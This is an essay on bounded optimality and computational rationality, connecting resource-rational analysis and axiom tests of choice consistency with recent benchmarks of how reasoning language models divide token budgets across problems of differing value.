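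The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The table shows the value of using each procedure alone under three kinds of time pressure.

| Time pressure | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline after 6 seconds | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
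| Each second costs 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Deadline equally likely at any moment in the first 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The 5-second procedure is the best of the three with either deadline, but the slowest is best when time merely costs something.

In this theory the utility function is the designer's, and the machine needn't represent it. An axiom test works in the opposite direction, from a system's choices to a utility function.

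Psychologists later applied the idea to people, as Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh did in 2014 under the name computational rationality. In 2015 Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum used the same name for an approach shared by research on brains, minds and machines. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi consider bounded optimality the closest older notion to their definition.

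Lieder and Griffiths call their version resource-rational analysis. Researchers state the problem a mind has to solve, then make assumptions about which mental operations it can perform and how much time and effort each one takes. From these they derive the procedure with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort it uses. They compare its predictions with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two don't match. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging whether more dots are moving left or right, people gathered more information than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would require, even though researchers had often concluded that people think too little before deciding.

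Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly solved this optimisation problem in advance and left people with simple rules that work well, so people don't have to solve it each time they make a decision. A language model would have to acquire such rules through training.

### When is it worth thinking longer?

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that has to choose without further calculation should choose A. If the agent first calculated B's true value, it would choose B half the time and A the other half, for an expected value of ½ × 18 + ½ × 10 = 14. This is 4 more than it would get by choosing A immediately, so the calculation is worth doing only if the resources it uses are worth less than 4.

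The value of a computation, in general, is

(expected value of the best choice afterwards) − (value of the best choice now) − (cost of the computation)

A computation that can't change the choice isn't worth any time or effort, even if it is informative. Suppose the calculation is right about B only 55% of the time. Even a result favouring B would raise its expected value to just 0.55 × 18 = 9.9, so A would still be the better choice. If the calculation is right 75% of the time, a result favouring B raises its expected value to 13.5, and the calculation is worth 1.75 before accounting for the time and effort it takes.

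*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule by which an agent performs whichever computation has the highest value and acts once none has a positive value. But an agent that considers only one computation at a time can stop too early. If two independent calculations, each right 55% of the time, both favour B, they raise B's expected value to about 10.8, which can change the choice even though neither calculation could do so alone.

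### A cycle that costs less than four cents

Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to use its computation fairly well, as Tversky's first set of gambles shows. Suppose a program chooses the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by only 1/24, as they do for neighbouring gambles, and otherwise chooses the gamble with the higher chance. Tversky expected this kind of rule to produce a cycle of preferences.

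The program gives up some average payout in the four choices between neighbours: 12.5 cents for taking the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 one, then about 10.4, 8.3 and 6.3 cents for the next three pairs. It takes the better gamble in the other six pairs, so it loses 37.5 cents over ten choices, or 3.75 cents per choice. If calculating the average payouts costs over 3.75 cents more per choice than using the shortcut, the cyclic program earns more after costs than a perfectly consistent program that does the calculations.

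The cyclic program still isn't the best one, because always taking the gamble with the higher chance of winning takes no more computation, is transitive, and loses nothing on these gambles. The example therefore shows only that inconsistency can be tolerable. The next table adds Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's second set, in which the larger prize always has the higher average payout. It lists each rule's average loss per choice, before subtracting anything for computation.

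| Rule | Forms a cycle? | Tversky's set | Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the average payouts | No | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Take the higher chance | No | $0.00 | $0.96 |
| Take the larger prize | No | $0.19 | $0.00 |
| Take the larger prize if the chances differ by 1/24, otherwise the higher chance | Yes | $0.04 | $0.77 |

A program that always takes the larger prize would pass a transitivity test and one that uses the cyclic rule would fail it, even though the first program loses five times as much on Tversky's gambles.

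The cyclic rule can even be the best of the three shortcuts. Suppose a system only ever chooses between neighbouring gambles from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's set and between more distant gambles from Tversky's. The cyclic rule is then the only one of the three that gets every choice right. A tester who offered the system all ten of Tversky's pairs would still find a cycle, but only by including choices the system never faces in use.

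Someone could run a money pump on the cyclic program, and bounded optimality counts such losses in proportion to how often they occur. If exact calculation costs 5 cents more per choice, the shortcut saves a net 1.25 cents per choice on Tversky's gambles. An exploiter who took 50 cents from the program once every 40 choices would cancel that saving.

### Do axiom tests give the field a foundation?

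Song and colleagues argue that axioms such as transitivity are a foundation for understanding computational rationality in AI systems. They cite Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum's definition, but their own standard is that some utility function fits the responses, which does not account for the resources that computing uses.

The experiment doesn't account for computation either. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so its one-token answers all require about the same amount. The results therefore can't show whether a model would have benefited from reasoning longer, or whether a much smaller model would have chosen just as well. Song and colleagues recognise that the one-token limit restricts reasoning, and they don't claim to have measured computation.

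Their claim is more plausible in a weaker form. To judge whether a system uses its computation well, we need to know what it is supposed to achieve. When no designer has stated an objective, consistent choices are evidence that one exists, and researchers can estimate it from the system's answers. The serious weakness of this inference is that a shortcut can look like a preference. Suppose a program always takes the option with the higher chance of winning. If testers concluded that it values every prize equally, they would rate its choices as perfect and as needing very little computation. But the program may be ignoring the prizes to save computation, and its owner may care about them a great deal.

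Failures can help identify the procedure a model uses to choose. Ku and colleagues point out that resource-rational analysis starts from departures from an ideal solution and looks for the procedures behind them. A preference cycle like Tversky's suggests a rule that ignores small differences, and a tester could check this by making the differences larger. Ku and colleagues also warn that a failure may come from the wording of a question or the method of evaluation, in which case the model is more capable than its answers suggest.

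Axiom tests can thus help identify a system's objective and some of its shortcuts. They can't show whether the shortcuts are worth taking, because that depends on how much computation each one saves and how much worse it makes the system's decisions.

### Do reasoning models spend tokens where they pay?

Reasoning models have made this a practical question, since every token of reasoning costs money and takes time. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) cites studies in which these models wrote at length about trivial problems and gave up too soon on promising approaches to hard ones.

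One remedy is to include the cost in training. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains, De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a model for each piece of reasoning by

ln(probability of the correct answer with the reasoning) − ln(probability without it) − γ × (number of tokens)

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the model writes 200 tokens, which cost 0.2. If they raise the probability of the correct answer from 25% to 50%, the gain is 0.69 and the reward is 0.49. If they raise it from 90% to 99%, the gain is only about 0.10 and the reward is negative. Models trained in this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. The reward is an imperfect measure of usefulness, however. An improvement from 1% to 2% earns as much as one from 25% to 50%, though few users would value them equally.

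Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that models learn to ration their effort even without a reward for saving tokens. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome by a known logical rule. A model could check the possible pairs one by one, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs each trial ruled out. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number of variables grew.

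The shift depended on the logical rule. With 16 variables, there are 120 possible pairs. If eight variables are 1 in a given trial, the rule is "and", and the outcome is 1, both of the right variables must be among those eight, which leaves 28 pairs. If the rule is "exactly one of the two", the same trial leaves 64. Elimination is therefore less useful with the second rule, and the models used it less, with Qwen hardly using it at all.

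Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that resource rationality emerges by itself, but the evidence seems weaker than that. Their best statistical model, based on the number of pairs and trials, explained little of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). The language models also wrote more on larger puzzles, but so would a fixed procedure that worked through every case. The study did not compare the length of the reasoning with the minimum needed, or vary the value of a correct answer. It shows that effort responds to the task, which is necessary but not sufficient for using effort well.

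How much effort a model spends depends much less on what an answer is worth. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. Each question had a visible point value, and the models could skip questions and answer in any order. A student taking such an exam would look for easy questions worth many points.

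The models mostly worked on questions in the order they appeared on the page, with an average correlation of 0.68 between the two orders. The correlation between a question's point value and the tokens spent on it was 0.00 in the shortest exams and only 0.11 in the longest. In exams with 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of them.

Fan and colleagues also estimated which questions offered the most points per token, using separate attempts in which each model had up to 40,960 tokens for a single question. In exams of ten questions ordered from easy to hard, the models were no better than chance at choosing the questions with the most points per token. They used about 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even in the separate attempts. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19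 percentage points lower than with the same questions in the opposite order.

Telling the models to plan their budget led most of them to attempt more questions but not to favour the valuable ones. In the longest exams, all seven models would have done better with an equal split of the budget, by five percentage points on average. In the shortest exams, the models' own approach was slightly better.

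Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested the planning separately. They gave 20 models pools of about 30 problems and asked each to decide in advance which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens. The budget was half of what the model had used to attempt the whole pool. They scored each plan by

(value of the plan − value of a random order) ÷ (best possible value − value of a random order)

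A model's plan scores 0.25 if it solves 9 problems when a random order would solve 8 and the best possible plan would solve 12. The average score was 0.10 when the model could exceed its allowance for a single problem as long as the total did not run out. The average fell to −0.60 when each allowance was a strict limit.

The models could get a negative score without choosing problems worse than at random, because the random planner had no binding token allowances in either case, while a model's plan got no credit for a problem if its allowance was even one token short. The models' main failing was forecasting their own token use. Keeping each plan's selection and order but replacing the allowances with the measured token use plus 20% recovered 89% of the difference between the two scores. Turning on extended reasoning generally made the models more accurate but didn't consistently improve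 their plans.

Training might also help here. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first teach a model to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and whether it is worth attempting. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to improve its decisions over a series of problems under a strict token limit.

### Comparing a system with its own best

A direct test of computational rationality has to measure the quality of a system's decisions and the computation it used, then compare the result with the best the same system could have achieved. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) comes closest to this. It gave models contests of six problems (three easy, two medium and one hard) with one shared budget, which was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. It also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of several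 budgets, and used those runs to calculate the expected number of problems the model would solve if it divided the contest budget in the best possible way.

The table shows the results for programming contests in which the models could run code. Each score is the average number of problems solved out of six.

| Model | Actual score, 20% budget | Best division, 20% budget | Actual score, 80% budget | Best division, 80% budget |
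|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Across mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with and without tools, the best division scored higher than the model actually did in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Having six problems in one prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. When the researchers showed two of the models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy fell by an average of just 1.1 percentage points.

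With the smaller budget, models that could use tools often used too much of it on some problems and had too little left for others they could have solved. With the larger budget, several models tended to stop partway through a problem they had solved when given it alone. Making DeepSeek try every problem briefly before using more of the budget on any of them raised its programming score at the 20% budget from 2.60 to 4.10, but the same rule lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48.

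The room for improvement is probably smaller than these gaps. The best division uses hindsight about which problems the model can solve, and with only five runs, lucky successes can make that division look better than it is. The gap alone can also mislead. At the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 nearly matched its own best and DeepSeek fell far short of its own, yet DeepSeek solved more problems, so a tester should report both the score and the gap.

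The same approach would work for choices between gambles. A tester could vary the stakes and the difficulty, charge the model for every token of reasoning, and score it by its winnings minus those charges. The tester would estimate the best achievable score by running the model on similar gambles at several fixed reasoning lengths and finding which length earned the most after costs for each kind of gamble. To avoid hindsight, the tester would define the kinds only by what the model can see in advance, such as prize size. Suppose that, after costs, answering immediately earns $1.00 per choice, using the best length for each kind earns $1.40, and the model earns $1.10. The model has then achieved a quarter of the possible gain over answering immediately.

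Part of this test would need no answer key. For a system that aims to maximize its average earnings, the best amount of reasoning stays the same if the prizes and the price of a token all rise tenfold. If only the token price rises, the system should never reason for longer. These are consistency conditions, like the axioms, but they apply to the use of computation.

### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

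A critic could say that computational rationality is empty if researchers can choose a system's limits and costs after seeing how it behaves. In the extreme case, a machine that can run only one program is bounded-optimal whatever that program does. Researchers have almost as much freedom when they assume costs. For Tversky's gambles, the cyclic rule beats exact calculation if calculating costs 5 cents more per choice than using the rule, but loses if it costs only 1 cent more.

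In their reply to commentaries on their article, Lieder and Griffiths accept that their method adds two adjustable parts to older rational models: the resources available and the penalty for using them. They see this flexibility as an advantage in explaining differences such as those between children's and adults' thinking, but they welcome proposals to limit the constraints that researchers can assume. They describe resource-rational analysis as a method for finding good explanations and don't claim that people are resource-rational. Researchers can end an analysis even if people's behavior is still far from the predicted optimum, provided they have made a reasonable attempt to model the constraints from evidence.

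The objection is weaker when researchers can measure the costs independently. This is hard for a brain, but anyone can count a language model's tokens and look up their price. In Fan and colleagues' exams, the prompt included the budget and the point values, so the researchers didn't have to guess either.

The assumed limits should also be those of the system being tested. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, uses the Rubik's cube to illustrate how human and computer limits differ. Computers can solve it in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the shortest solution in a very large table. The fastest people need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Those methods suit human memory but would be a poor choice for a machine that can store the table. Likewise, a shortcut that is sensible for a person comparing gambles may be a mistake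 for a model that can multiply with very little compute.

Deciding which programs to count as available is harder. Wang and colleagues consider only different ways for the same trained model to divide its budget. A developer who can retrain the model has many more options and could reasonably hold the model to a higher standard.

Some behaviour can't be optimal under any fixed costs, even if we don't know what those costs are. Suppose a model answers the same kind of question correctly 80% of the time when the prize is $1, but only 60% of the time when it is $100. For the less accurate method to be optimal at $100, the more accurate one must cost at least $20 more, since the extra 20 percentage points are worth $20. For the more accurate method to be optimal at $1, it can cost at most 20 cents more. No fixed cost satisfies both conditions, so the behaviour could be optimal only if the same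 reasoning cost more when the prize was larger. That may be true of a nervous person, but a language model's tokens have the same price in both cases.
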